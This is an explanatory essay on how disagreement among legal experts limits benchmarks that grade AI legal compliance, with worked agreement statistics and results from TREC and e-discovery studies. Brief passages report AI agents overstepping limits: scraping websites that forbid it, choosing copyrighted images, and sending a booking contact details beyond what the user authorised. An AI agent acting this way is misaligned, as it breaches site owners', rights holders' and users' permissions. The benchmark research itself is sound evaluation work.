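# Disagreement among legal experts as a limit on grading AI legal compliance

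## How lawyers' judgements become grades for AI legal compliance

An evaluation of AI legal compliance tests whether an AI system follows the law, or whether it can recognise when someone else has broken it. Demand for these tests grew with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that browse websites, open files and send messages for a user. In doing so, an agent can breach a contract or infringe a copyright. A court decides whether one party broke one rule on one occasion, usually long after the event. Courts can't rule on thousands of agent transcripts, so researchers ask lawyers to judge them and use their answers as the answer key. But lawyers often disagree about how the same rule applies to the same facts, which makes it unclear how well a grade based on their answers measures legal compliance.

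Researchers usually grade AI legal compliance with a compliance benchmark, a set of cases labelled by whether someone obeyed a legal rule. Each label records one lawyer's judgement on one case. The gold label is the single answer that researchers treat as correct, and they usually derive it from several lawyers' labels.

### An agent's conduct and an AI's legal opinion

An AI system can state a rule correctly and still break it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore separates tests of whether an AI system acts legally from the much larger body of work on how well it performs legal tasks, including judging whether somebody else complied. Both kinds of test need a legal answer key, but lawyers contribute at different stages.

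*ScrapeBench* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026) grades conduct. It tested six AI agents by telling them to scrape popular websites (copy their content automatically). Each website had a label for whether its terms of service or its robots.txt file (instructions for automated visitors) explicitly prohibited scraping. An agent committed a violation if it fetched a content page from a website labelled as prohibiting scraping. When told only to scrape, five of the six agents complied with the prohibition on almost none of the 1,626 websites that had one.

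All the legal judgement in that result is in the labels. GPT-5.2, a language model, applied them under a scheme that two legally trained co-authors helped to develop, and the team then labelled a 15% sample by hand. The hand labels matched the model's on 97.9% of the terms of service and 98.9% of the robots.txt files. Agreement was this high in large part because the question was only whether the text contained an explicit prohibition. Imperial and his co-authors had also excluded websites that allowed scraping on conditions, and those are the cases on which lawyers would probably start to disagree.

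Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt (2026) also fixed the law in advance in *Copyright-Bench*. Their agents chose pictures for websites, merchandise and pitch decks from a pool of 100 public-domain and 100 copyrighted photographs, and the violation rate is the share of tasks in which an agent picked at least one copyrighted picture. They excluded situations in which a fair use defence (the American doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying) would be plausible. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the values that agents passed to their software tools with a rubric that cites EU law for every entry. They wanted a check that a computer could run without interpretation, and they concede that, as a result, their tools mostly accept only preset options, while real tools are more open-ended.

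These designs work by using only clear cases, on which nearly all competent lawyers agree. Much of what an agent does is less clear-cut, and someone has to read the transcript, the record of each step the agent took. The final answer is not enough because, as *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) points out, it does not show whether the agent checked its authorization or minimized its access to data.

Graders can agree on what an AI agent did and still disagree about whether it was allowed. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a human and an AI grader (a language model that labels cases in place of a person) each judged 100 transcripts. They agreed on all 100 about whether the agent had finished its task, and on 97 about whether it had exceeded its authority. In one of the other three, a user had asked the agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also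 sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human judged that the extra details exceeded the permission to send dates, while the AI grader labelled them harmless context. The rule in this case was a user's instruction, but statutory terms such as "necessary" data or "appropriate" safeguards can cause the same kind of disagreement.

### From a case to a score

The other thing to grade is an AI system's opinion of someone else's conduct. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually complete example that shows each step between a case and a score.

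The lawyers applied one article of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, to the facts in an excerpt of technical documentation. The article was chosen from five that cover such matters as risk management, data governance and human oversight. Each excerpt described a fictional high-risk AI system, such as one that scores credit applicants or proctors exams. A language model wrote 120 of these excerpts, under instructions to make some compliant and to plant a breach in others.

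Six people with legal training (qualified lawyers, law graduates and law students) attended a session on the Act and received written instructions to rate the probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) and give their reasons. Marino and colleagues chose a scale over a yes or no because they regard compliance as a matter of judgement. Three of the six then scored each excerpt independently, which produced 360 labels. Independent scoring matters because graders who confer first may agree only because one of them was more persuasive.

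When a panel of lawyers labels the same case, researchers have to combine the labels into one before they can grade a model against them. They can use the majority, mean or median. Marino and colleagues took the median. On one credit-scoring excerpt, the three experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5, so the gold label was 5. An AI system that answered 1 would have agreed with one of the experts and still received the largest error the scale allows.

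The alternative is adjudication, in which another lawyer, usually a more senior one, settles the dispute. *MAUD* (2023), a dataset of questions about merger agreements, was labelled by law students who were given 70 to 100 hours of training and worked in teams of three. Each team either agreed on an answer or passed the question to an experienced mergers lawyer, and an experienced mergers lawyer also reviewed every answer at the end. Nobody kept the records needed to calculate how far the students had differed. Disagreement can still be measured when an arbiter is used. *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, for example, compares agreement between annotators before and after an arbiter corrected their labels.

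Makers of legal machine-learning datasets normally discard disagreement between annotators. In *I beg to differ*, Braun (2023) reviewed how they handle conflicting labels and found that every dataset in the review had removed all trace of them. The accompanying papers often barely explained how the original labels became the gold standard. Readers of a finished benchmark therefore cannot tell whether three lawyers readily agreed on a label or split two to one.

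The last step is to compare the AI's answers with the experts'. Marino and colleagues gave ten language models from 2025 the same excerpts and nearly the same instructions as the experts, and measured how close each model came to the median expert. When an agent's conduct is graded, the gold label instead applies to what the agent did, and the score is the share of transcripts judged lawful. In both cases, an error in the gold label directly affects the grade.

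Having lawyers grade AI outputs is expensive. *There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that outputs in fields like law typically need manual evaluation, often by several trained annotators so that they can resolve disagreements. Cost is one reason panels are small and AI graders are attractive.

### Measuring how far lawyers agree

In a hypothetical example, two lawyers each label the same 100 agent transcripts as lawful or unlawful. They agree that 60 are lawful and 20 are unlawful. They disagree on the remaining 20, with each lawyer labelling as unlawful ten that the other considers lawful.

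Raw agreement is the share of cases to which the two give the same label, here 80 in 100, or 0.80. It is easy to understand, but it can be high simply because one label is much more common than the other. If a careful lawyer finds five violations in 100 transcripts, a colleague who labels every transcript "lawful" without reading any will agree with that lawyer 95% of the time. Most agents on most days do nothing illegal, so a realistic sample of transcripts will often contain few violations, and high raw agreement on it may show nothing about whether lawyers can agree on what a violation is.

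Cohen's kappa is the standard repair. It subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is raw agreement and Pₑ is chance agreement, which depends on how often each lawyer uses each label. In the example, both lawyers say "lawful" 70 times and "unlawful" 30 times. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would both say "lawful" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the cases and both say "unlawful" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so the two lawyers are a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

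The mix of cases matters a great deal. In each row below the lawyers agree on 80 transcripts and split evenly on 20.

| Both say lawful | Both say unlawful | Split | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 80 | 0 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |

In the bottom row, the lawyers never agree that a violation occurred, and kappa drops below zero. That seems a fair judgement of their ability to identify violations together, but it may be too harsh a judgement of the lawyers generally, and statisticians have long complained about this. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through cases like this, in which observed agreement is high but kappa is low or negative. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once one category accounts for more than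 about 60% of cases, as it does in the 100-transcript example.

A more basic objection is that kappa estimates chance agreement as if graders were always guessing. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* reports the criticism that no real grader does this. Two lawyers may both say "lawful" nearly every time because they correctly see that nearly every transcript is lawful, yet kappa treats this agreement as chance. The sensible course is to publish the full table of each grader's judgements, from which readers can calculate any of these figures.

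Kappa in its basic form handles two graders and unordered labels. Krippendorff's alpha covers any number of graders, ordered scales such as 1 to 5, and gaps where someone skipped a case. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement observed between the graders, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. On an ordered scale, larger gaps count for more, so a 1 against a 5 lowers alpha more than a 4 against a 5. For the 100 transcripts, Dₒ is 0.20. Dₑ is the probability that two labels drawn at random from the pool of 200 (140 "lawful", 60 "unlawful") will differ, which is about 0.42. Alpha is then 0.526, compared with a kappa of 0.524. The two are this close because both lawyers use "unlawful" equally often. They differ more when one lawyer is much stricter than the other.

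### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe these numbers in words, most of which come from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They chose these labels to discuss one example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis, and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff's rule for alpha is stricter. As quoted in Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate*, it is customary to require 0.800, and 0.667 is the lowest conceivable limit where tentative conclusions are acceptable. The two invented lawyers' agreement is therefore "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, but too low for their data to be usable under Krippendorff's rule. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*,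 a guide to these measures, notes that the descriptive thresholds are not universally accepted.

James also warns that scores are not always comparable across measures. The same two lawyers on the same 100 transcripts score 0.80 on raw agreement, 0.52 on kappa and about 0.66 on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa. Even a single statistic can give different values for the same ratings, depending on how it treats the numbers. Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 for one set of ratings when the numbers are treated as names, 0.815 as ranks, 0.849 as evenly spaced values and 0.797 as ratios.

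In *AIReg-Bench*, the legal experts' agreement with one another was an alpha of 0.651. The best of the ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.863 against the experts' median, on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The model may have agreed with the lawyers better than they agreed among themselves, but these two figures can't establish that because they are different statistics that measure different comparisons. Alpha compares individual experts with each other, while the kappa figure compares the model with the median of three experts, which reduces the effect of any one expert's quirks. The same model matched the median exactly 60% of the time.

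In the example of the two lawyers and their 100 transcripts, the agent broke the law 20 times if both lawyers must see a violation for it to count, or 40 times if only one must. If a third lawyer broke the 20 ties and the results became gold labels, an AI system judging the same transcripts might match 85 of them, more than the 80 on which the first two lawyers agreed. That score wouldn't show whether the system understood the law better than either of them or happened to share the tie-breaker's leanings on questions that had no right answer.

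## The view that agreement among lawyers limits what a grade can show

Some researchers conclude from disagreements like this one that a grade can never be more reliable than the graders. They argue that if lawyers' labels are the only way to know the right answer, nobody can show that an AI system is more accurate than the lawyers are consistent. They also argue that if two systems' scores differ by less than the lawyers differ among themselves, the gap doesn't show that either system is better.

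The two lawyers split on 20 of their 100 transcripts, so a system that answers "lawful" or "unlawful" has to contradict one of them on each of those 20. If it matches both lawyers on the other 80, its scores against the two average 90. No system can average higher, even one that is always right about the law. A system might score 100 against one lawyer and 80 against the other, but no one could tell from the labels which lawyer had the law right.

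A small gap between two systems' scores may depend on which lawyer's labels are used. Suppose one system matches the first lawyer on 88 transcripts and a rival matches on 84. Replacing the first lawyer's labels with the second's changes 20 entries in the answer key, which could easily put the rival ahead.

### The 65% bound in information retrieval

The idea is older than AI legal benchmarks and comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Researchers score a search system on a fixed set of documents and topics, using human judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system finds, and precision is the share of the documents it finds that are relevant. Both figures change if a different person decides what is relevant.

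Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, measured how much difference the choice of assessor makes, using material from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of search evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. One assessor wrote each topic and judged its documents, and two others independently judged a sample of the same documents. NIST used 14 assessors in all. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on newer material in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*. They describe the original sample as at most 200 documents per topic that the first assessor had marked relevant, plus 200 marked non-relevant. Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*,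 put the total at 14,968 judgements per set of assessors, on 13,435 documents and 49 topics.

Voorhees measured agreement by overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them marked relevant. Overlap was 42.1% between the first and second assessors, 49.4% between the first and third, and 42.6% between the second and third. Each pair therefore disagreed about more than half of the documents that either assessor marked relevant.

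Voorhees concluded that the "practical upper bound" for a search system is 65% precision at 65% recall, because humans agree with one another at about that level. For example, if two assessors each pick 100 documents and have 65 in common, each has 65% recall and 65% precision by the other's standard. The shared documents are 48% of the 135 that at least one of them picked. A system that scored above 65% on both measures would agree with one assessor more closely than another competent assessor does. A slide on NIST's website attributes a "ceiling effect" in TREC results to inconsistent judgements, and the 65% figure to Voorhees.

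Voorhees was testing whether a change of assessor would change which search systems ranked highest, and the main result was that it mostly didn't. NIST gives the average Kendall correlation between the rankings as 0.938, where 1 means an identical order. This means that about 97 of every 100 pairs of systems kept their order. According to other NIST slides, absolute scores are not meaningful, but comparisons between systems almost always hold when the assessor changes.

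That counts against the claim that small differences in score mean nothing. If two systems are graded on the same flawed labels, and the flaws are unrelated to either system, they lower both scores by about the same amount. In the example of the scores of 88 and 84, the order reverses only if the higher-scoring system's answers matched the first lawyer's noticeably more often than the other system's did on the 20 transcripts where the lawyers disagreed.

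Parry and colleagues found a case where disagreement does limit what a score can show. They had eight retrieval academics re-judge a 2019 TREC collection of 43 queries, with two new assessors for each query. Agreement was low, but the ranking of systems again stayed fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.897. They then scored the new assessors' combined judgements as if they had come from a search system. The humans scored about 0.81 out of 1 on a measure of the top ten results, and the leading AI systems scored 0.78 to 0.80. At that level, the collection could no longer distinguish the best systems from the human judges. Parry and colleagues suggest that a score above 0.81 might only show that a system has overfitted to the original assessors' opinions. Disagreement therefore has little effect on most comparisons between systems, but it greatly weakens the claim that a system has become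 better than the experts.

### Lawyers' work, reviewed again

In American litigation, each side must hand over potentially relevant documents when the other side requests them. Lawyers call this process discovery and call a document that falls within the request "responsive". *Evaluation of Information Retrieval for E-Discovery* (Oard, Baron and colleagues, 2010) describes a multi-year effort at TREC to develop evaluation methods for this work. Many lawyers doubted that findings like Voorhees's applied to them. Grossman and Cormack call this attitude "legal exceptionalism" and trace it partly to the assumptions that a legal request defines relevance more precisely than an ordinary search topic does and that lawyers are better at judging it.

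*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) tested how well reviewers agree by having documents from a real legal review coded again. When Verizon acquired MCI, the US Department of Justice demanded documents, and 225 attorneys reviewed 1.6 million items. They worked 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two new teams, each with five experienced reviewers, coded the same random sample of 5,000 documents without being told the original decisions.

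Team A agreed with the original attorneys on 75.6% of the documents and Team B on 72.0%. The two new teams agreed with each other on 70.3%, with a kappa of only 0.238. The attorneys had marked 9.8% of the sample as responsive, while Team A marked 24.2% and Team B 28.8%. Oot, a senior Verizon litigator and one of the three authors, then settled the 1,487 documents on which the new teams disagreed. He sided with Team A on 796 and Team B on 691, so neither team was obviously more careless than the other.

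Grossman and Cormack calculated the overlaps from the published counts. The overlap was 16.3% and 15.8% between the attorneys and the new teams, and 28.1% between the new teams. All three figures are far below what Voorhees had found. The samples are too different for an exact comparison, but the results do not support legal exceptionalism.

Two commercial computer systems also sorted the full collection. The table compares each team and system with the original review. F1 combines precision and recall into one figure, and the kappas are calculated from the published counts. The bottom row shows the results for a hypothetical reviewer who rejects every document in the sample.

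| Compared with the original review | Raw agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 75.6% | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Team B | 72.0% | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| System C | 83.2% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| System D | 83.6% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Everything marked non-responsive | 90.2% | 0 | 0 |

The computer systems agreed with the attorneys more than the new human teams did on all three measures. Roitblat and colleagues wrote that legal discovery generally lacks a reliable ground truth, and they argued only that the software did at least as well as a second human review, not that it understood the request better. They explained that software applies a standard more evenly than people do, so two groups of people will tend to disagree more than one group of people and a computer system.

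The software's lead was about ten points of F1 at most. When Grossman and Cormack rescored Team A against the senior litigator's adjudicated labels instead of the original attorneys' decisions, its F1 rose from 28% to 68%. Changing the answer key therefore made about four times as much difference as changing from people to software, and they judged the comparison inconclusive. Some of the 40-point rise is an artefact, because the adjudicated key kept every label on which Teams A and B had agreed, so each team was scored partly against its own labels. Even so, the software's lead is the best legal example of a difference too small to interpret.

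The low agreement partly reflects the conditions of the original review. Roitblat and colleagues note that few of the 225 attorneys knew much about the business issues or the case strategy, and that the long hours almost certainly caused fatigue and inattention. But other reviews found similar levels of agreement under easier conditions. In the legal part of TREC in 2008, volunteer assessors, most of them law students, worked at their own pace and agreed with earlier assessors on 71.3% of a small set of documents. Barnett and Godjevac (2011) compared seven groups of reviewers on one legal dataset and also found low agreement, with no group clearly better than the rest.

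### How the assumption spread

Researchers who build language software adopted the same reasoning, apparently without anyone having established it. For *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen searched for its source and had a professional search service do the same. They quote six papers that state the assumption explicitly, some by leading researchers, and none of the six cites anything to support it.

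The quotations also describe different limits. Resnik and Lin wrote of an upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". Ormandjieva, Hussain and Kosseim wrote of "upper bounds on the accuracy of any classifier". The second is a much stronger claim, since software can be more accurate than anyone can measure. Boguslav and Cohen collected 20 systems that had scored above the agreement between annotators, so the agreement figure is not a hard limit on scores either.

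More careful versions of this view are still in use. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (October 2026) had AI graders and human experts judge answers on subjects such as sepsis and cardiology. The AI graders agreed with the experts (kappas of 0.59 and 0.55) more than the experts agreed with one another (0.48). The evaluation describes this as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it". This interpretation is the most defensible form of the ceiling view, because it limits what anyone may infer from a score and leaves open how good the AI graders are.

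### Why law seems to fit

Lawyers who disagree about whether an agent collected only "necessary" data have no independent test to settle the question, as radiologists who disagree about a scan often do with a biopsy. They can only ask another lawyer. A court ruling has an authority that an opinion lacks and settles the matter for the parties, but the judge is also a lawyer, and few disputes get as far as a ruling.

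*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), which tests whether AI-written legal research reports in Chinese cite the law properly, contains both kinds of question. Its two experts agreed perfectly on whether a cited law exists, which can be looked up in a database. They sometimes disagreed on whether the report represents the law faithfully and whether the law applies to the problem, which both take interpretation. These disagreements were infrequent (kappa on the overall score for cited laws was 0.93), so a lack of outside checks does not by itself produce a low ceiling. But without such checks, only more legal judgement can settle a disagreement between lawyers.

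Many legal benchmarks also use too few lawyers to measure how much disagreement limits a grade. *LegalCiteTrust* uses one primary expert's labels as its human reference and a second expert's only to check stability. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests how well language models extract the reasoning from court judgments, two annotators both worked on 20 of the 50 judgments, and the scores on each of the other 30 come from one person. *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026) measured agreement on ten cases. When only one person has labelled a case, a system's score on it shows how well the system matches that person, but not where other lawyers would disagree.

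Adding lawyers reveals the disagreement, but the result can then depend on how researchers combine the labels. *TenetBench* (2026), which covers Russian codes of professional ethics, used three annotators and an adjudicator. One proportion it reports from the human labels is 13.6% using the adjudicator's decisions and 18.9% using the majority's. Marino and colleagues built one of the better-staffed compliance benchmarks, but they consider their experts' agreement too low for strong conclusions.

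Disagreement is also routine in the courts, where lawyers argue opposite sides of the same facts, appeal courts reverse trial judges, and judges on the same panel write dissents. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, since people mostly litigate cases worth arguing about, and the clear ones never reach a judge. But they do make it hard to dismiss every split between lawyers as a mistake. Roitblat and colleagues quote the lawyers who served as authorities for TREC's legal topics making this point about their own work: "Lawyers can and do draw these lines differently for different types of opponents". Responsiveness may be an extreme case, as it depends partly on litigation strategy, and whether an agent broke a data protection rule should depend less on who is asking.

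### Three different ceilings

People who say that agreement among lawyers sets a ceiling may mean a limit on the score a system can get, on how accurate the grader can be, or on how lawful an AI system can be. They often switch between these claims, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The limit on scores has the best support. *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall* (Cormack and Grossman, 2017) explains that as a system's score approaches this limit, the test increasingly measures whether the system can reproduce the flaws in the gold labels. No system can reproduce random flaws, and only a system with similar flaws can reproduce systematic ones. A suspiciously high score may therefore mean that the system shares the labels' flaws.

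People often misjudge how high this limit is. The two lawyers agree on only 80 of their 100 transcripts, but the highest possible average score is 90. The limit can also change from one set of labels to another. At TREC in 2008, the legal search firm H5 reached 62.4% recall at 81.0% precision on one legal request, which Grossman and Cormack count as exceeding Voorhees's bound. Teams in that exercise could spend up to ten hours with the authority on the topic, who also ruled on appeals against the assessors' labels. One person's reading therefore guided both the searches and the decisions on disputed labels, so inconsistency lowered the score less.

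Disagreement between two lawyers limits how accurate they can be on average. If a yes-or-no question has a right answer and they split on it, one of them is wrong, so two lawyers who split on 20 cases in 100 can't average more than 90% accuracy. One of them may still be right every time. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since two lawyers who share a mistaken reading of a statute will agree and both be wrong. Grossman and Cormack make the related point that overlap reveals little about how accurate any particular assessor is. The limit on two individual lawyers also doesn't automatically apply to a panel, whose combined label might be more accurate than any member's.

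The argument does not limit how lawful an AI system can be. If a rule has a definite meaning, an agent either follows it or breaks it, however badly people grade the result. Disagreement among lawyers can at most prevent graders from distinguishing an agent that nearly always complies from one that always does.

An agent tested on its own conduct can even avoid the disagreement. The agent that sent a booking contact more than the performance dates created the contested case itself. Had it sent only the dates, or asked first, the graders would have had no reason to disagree. If an agent did this consistently, every lawyer could label every transcript "lawful", though the agent would interrupt its user more often and sometimes leave useful work undone. A system that gives opinions on other people's conduct can't do the same, because the researchers choose the cases.

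## The view that disagreement is error and can be averaged out

The statistical reply to the ceiling view assumes that every case has a right answer and that each lawyer's label is a noisy reading of it. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when several lawyers label the same case, so a panel's majority should be more accurate than its individual members. An AI system can also agree with the lawyers more than they agree with each other, because it doesn't have to share their mistakes.

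### The arithmetic of independent mistakes

A faultless system would disagree with a lawyer less often than two lawyers disagree with each other, because either lawyer may be wrong but the system can't be.

The 100 transcripts show how much less often. Suppose each lawyer is right with probability p on every transcript, lawful or unlawful, and a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. Call this the error model. The lawyers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has to happen 80% of the time:

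p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

This gives p ≈ 0.887. Both lawyers are then right on about 79 transcripts, both are wrong on about one, and exactly one is right on the other 20. A faultless system can expect to score about 89% against either lawyer, well above their 80% agreement with each other. The highest possible average against these two lawyers is 90%, which a system can reach only by repeating the mistake they share.

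The error model also implies that only about 24 transcripts are unlawful, although each lawyer found 30 violations. There are more lawful transcripts than unlawful ones to misjudge, so each lawyer wrongly flags eight or nine lawful transcripts and misses only about three violations.

An imperfect system can still agree with the lawyers more often than they agree with each other. If its mistakes are independent of theirs, it only has to be more accurate than they are.

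A majority of three lawyers is right when at least two of them are, which has probability 3p² − 2p³, or about 96.5%. For a majority of five, the figure is 98.8%. A faultless system would, on average, get these same scores against such panels, so on this view the ceiling mostly depends on how many lawyers the researchers can afford. They can also improve on a simple vote by estimating from the data how each expert tends to err, and then giving each label a probability of being correct, as Rzhetsky, Shatkay and Wilbur (2009) do in *How to Get the Most out of Your Curation Effort*.

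### Real and simulated systems that beat annotator agreement

The 20 systems that Boguslav and Cohen collected come from six papers, four of them biomedical. The tasks range from finding key events in clinical notes to detecting deception in data from real trials. Median agreement between annotators was 0.75, and the median system scored 0.836. But Boguslav and Cohen had searched for papers in which a system beat the annotators. When they added systems that did not, the median score fell to 0.638, while median agreement was 0.750.

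The comparison is also loose because it is mostly between a system's F1 and the annotators' kappa, which are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero. Chance agreement is often that low when annotators mark phrases in a text, but it was 0.58 on the 100 transcripts. Boguslav and Cohen argue that their results aren't noise, since scores rise with agreement across the 20 systems (a correlation of 0.807). This is weak evidence because an easier task will raise both figures whether or not any system has really beaten the annotators. The 20 systems are good evidence that scores can exceed the agreement figure, but not of how often they do.

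Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measures throughout. Each item was a single number drawn from a bell curve. Two simulated annotators labelled each item positive or negative at random, with a greater chance of "positive" for higher numbers. Both labelled the same 100 test items. Each also labelled half of 1,000 training items, on which a simple statistical classifier was trained to predict their labels.

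Over 100 runs, the annotators' agreement with each other averaged an F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16. The classifier's agreement with them was higher, at an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of 0.35, because it always gave the more probable label, while the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one.

Richie and colleagues then varied the conditions. They gave the annotators different thresholds, made their labels more consistent, let them use a second factor that the classifier didn't have, and made some of the classifiers noisy. The classifier still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions the classifier lacked the second factor, and in seven it was also noisy. An AI system grading legal compliance could be in the same position if the lawyers use information that it lacks, such as how a regulator enforces a rule in practice.

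The classifier's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved further apart. It had learned a compromise between the strict annotator and the lenient one, which was closer to each of them than they were to each other. If a strict lawyer and a lenient lawyer read "necessary" data differently, a system could exceed their rate of agreement in the same way, without showing which of them had read the statute correctly. The simulation has no right answers, only the probability of each label, so a system that exceeds the agreement rate is not necessarily more accurate than the lawyers.

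### Bounds on accuracy without an answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) sets out which extra assumptions would be enough to show that a system is more accurate than humans. It assumes that every case has a right answer that nobody can observe, and derives two bounds from agreement alone.

The bound on the annotators needs the assumption that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual. The chance that both are right is then at least the product of their accuracies. Since two annotators who are both right must agree, their agreement can't be lower than that product. Averaging over all pairs gives:

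average accuracy of the annotators ≤ √(average agreement)

The guarantee is exact only if the average includes each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves, which loosens the bound. For two lawyers who agree on 80% of cases, including self-agreement raises the bound from √0.80 (0.894) to √0.90 (0.949).

The bound on the system needs a different assumption, that when the panel's label is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The system then gains no more agreement by repeating the panel's mistakes than it loses by being right when the panel is wrong, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its agreement with the panel. A system is therefore more accurate than the average annotator if its agreement with the panel is above the annotators' bound.

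Xu and his co-authors tested this on images with known answers, where ten annotators had to pick the most common colour or shape, and both assumptions held. They then applied the method to published results. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the exact bound for the human annotators was 0.904. A 2020 system scored 0.919 for agreement with the human majority, and the researchers were more than 99.9% confident that it beat the average annotator. On a five-way test of sentence sentiment, the best system they listed scored 0.591, below both the exact human bound of 0.790 and the tighter bound of 0.660, which leaves out self-agreement.

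SNLI has 10,000 test cases, far more than most panels of lawyers could label. Suppose three lawyers agree pairwise on 80% of transcripts and a faultless system matches their majority on 96.5%. By these formulas, it would take about 900 transcripts, or over 3,000 with the exact bound, to be 95% confident that the system is more accurate than the average lawyer, whereas Marino and colleagues had 120 excerpts.

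The assumption about the system may also be false for legal questions. On a yes-or-no question, it requires the system to be right at least half the time when the panel is wrong. But a language model trained on the commentaries the lawyers studied may repeat the lawyers' mistakes, and its agreement with the panel would then overstate its accuracy.

### The limit on graded scales

When lawyers give graded scores, such as a probability of compliance from 1 to 5, the equivalent calculation uses reliability. This is the correlation to expect between two independent sets of ratings of the same cases. If one lawyer's ratings have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of n lawyers:

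Rₙ = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*SCRIBE* (2026), which compares models' ratings with people's, explains that a system whose scores equal the true values has an expected correlation of √Rₙ with that mean. With few cases, a measured correlation can still exceed this limit by chance, as *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) notes about its own ceilings.

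*LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from 340 law exams, provides legal figures for the formula. Three legal experts scored the same 50 answers from 0 to 10, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.70. If r is 0.70, a perfect system's expected correlation would be 0.84 with one expert, 0.94 with the mean of three and 0.96 with the mean of five.

The same test compared a panel of AI graders with each expert in turn. On 34 to 37 of the 50 answers, depending on the expert, the panel's score was closer than the expert's to the mean of the other two experts. This would be expected if disagreement is error, because combining several graders' scores removes some of the noise. But a grader that simply avoided extreme scores might have had the same advantage.

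The limit can be high even when individual raters agree poorly, provided there are enough of them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), trained raters of spoken fluency had an average correlation of only 0.39 with one another, but the mean of 80 raters was reliable enough to put the limit at 0.99. A single rater's correlation with that mean was about 0.62. A system that correlated with the mean at 0.80 would therefore be well below the limit but closer to the consensus than a typical rater.

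Sometimes the calculation shows that disagreement among raters isn't the main problem. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (Parkinson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rates how safe streets look. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.262 with local people's ratings, although disagreement among those people would have allowed a correlation as high as 0.737.

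However, correlation ignores consistent differences in strictness. If one lawyer always scores two points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly, though they may disagree about every borderline case.

### When there is no error to average out

The same 80% agreement can arise without anyone making a mistake. Suppose 60 of the 100 transcripts are clear cases and the other 40 are contested, with lawyers evenly divided on each. Two lawyers will agree on all the clear cases and, by chance, on about half of the contested ones, for a total of about 80. If 50 of the clear cases are lawful and 10 are unlawful, this split model also reproduces the rest of the table, with 60 transcripts that both lawyers call lawful, 20 that both call unlawful and 20 on which they differ.

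The best score that any system can expect is now 80%, from all 60 clear cases and half of the contested ones. Adding lawyers to the panel doesn't raise this limit, because when the profession is evenly divided on a question, the majority vote of any odd-sized panel is a coin toss, whether the panel has three members or 101.

*From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, 2009) analyses a model of this kind, in which annotators agree on easy items and label hard ones at random. It shows that kappa estimates the share of easy items if easy and hard items have the same mix of labels. With equal numbers of "lawful" and "unlawful" labels, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60, so an estimated 60 in 100 cases are easy.

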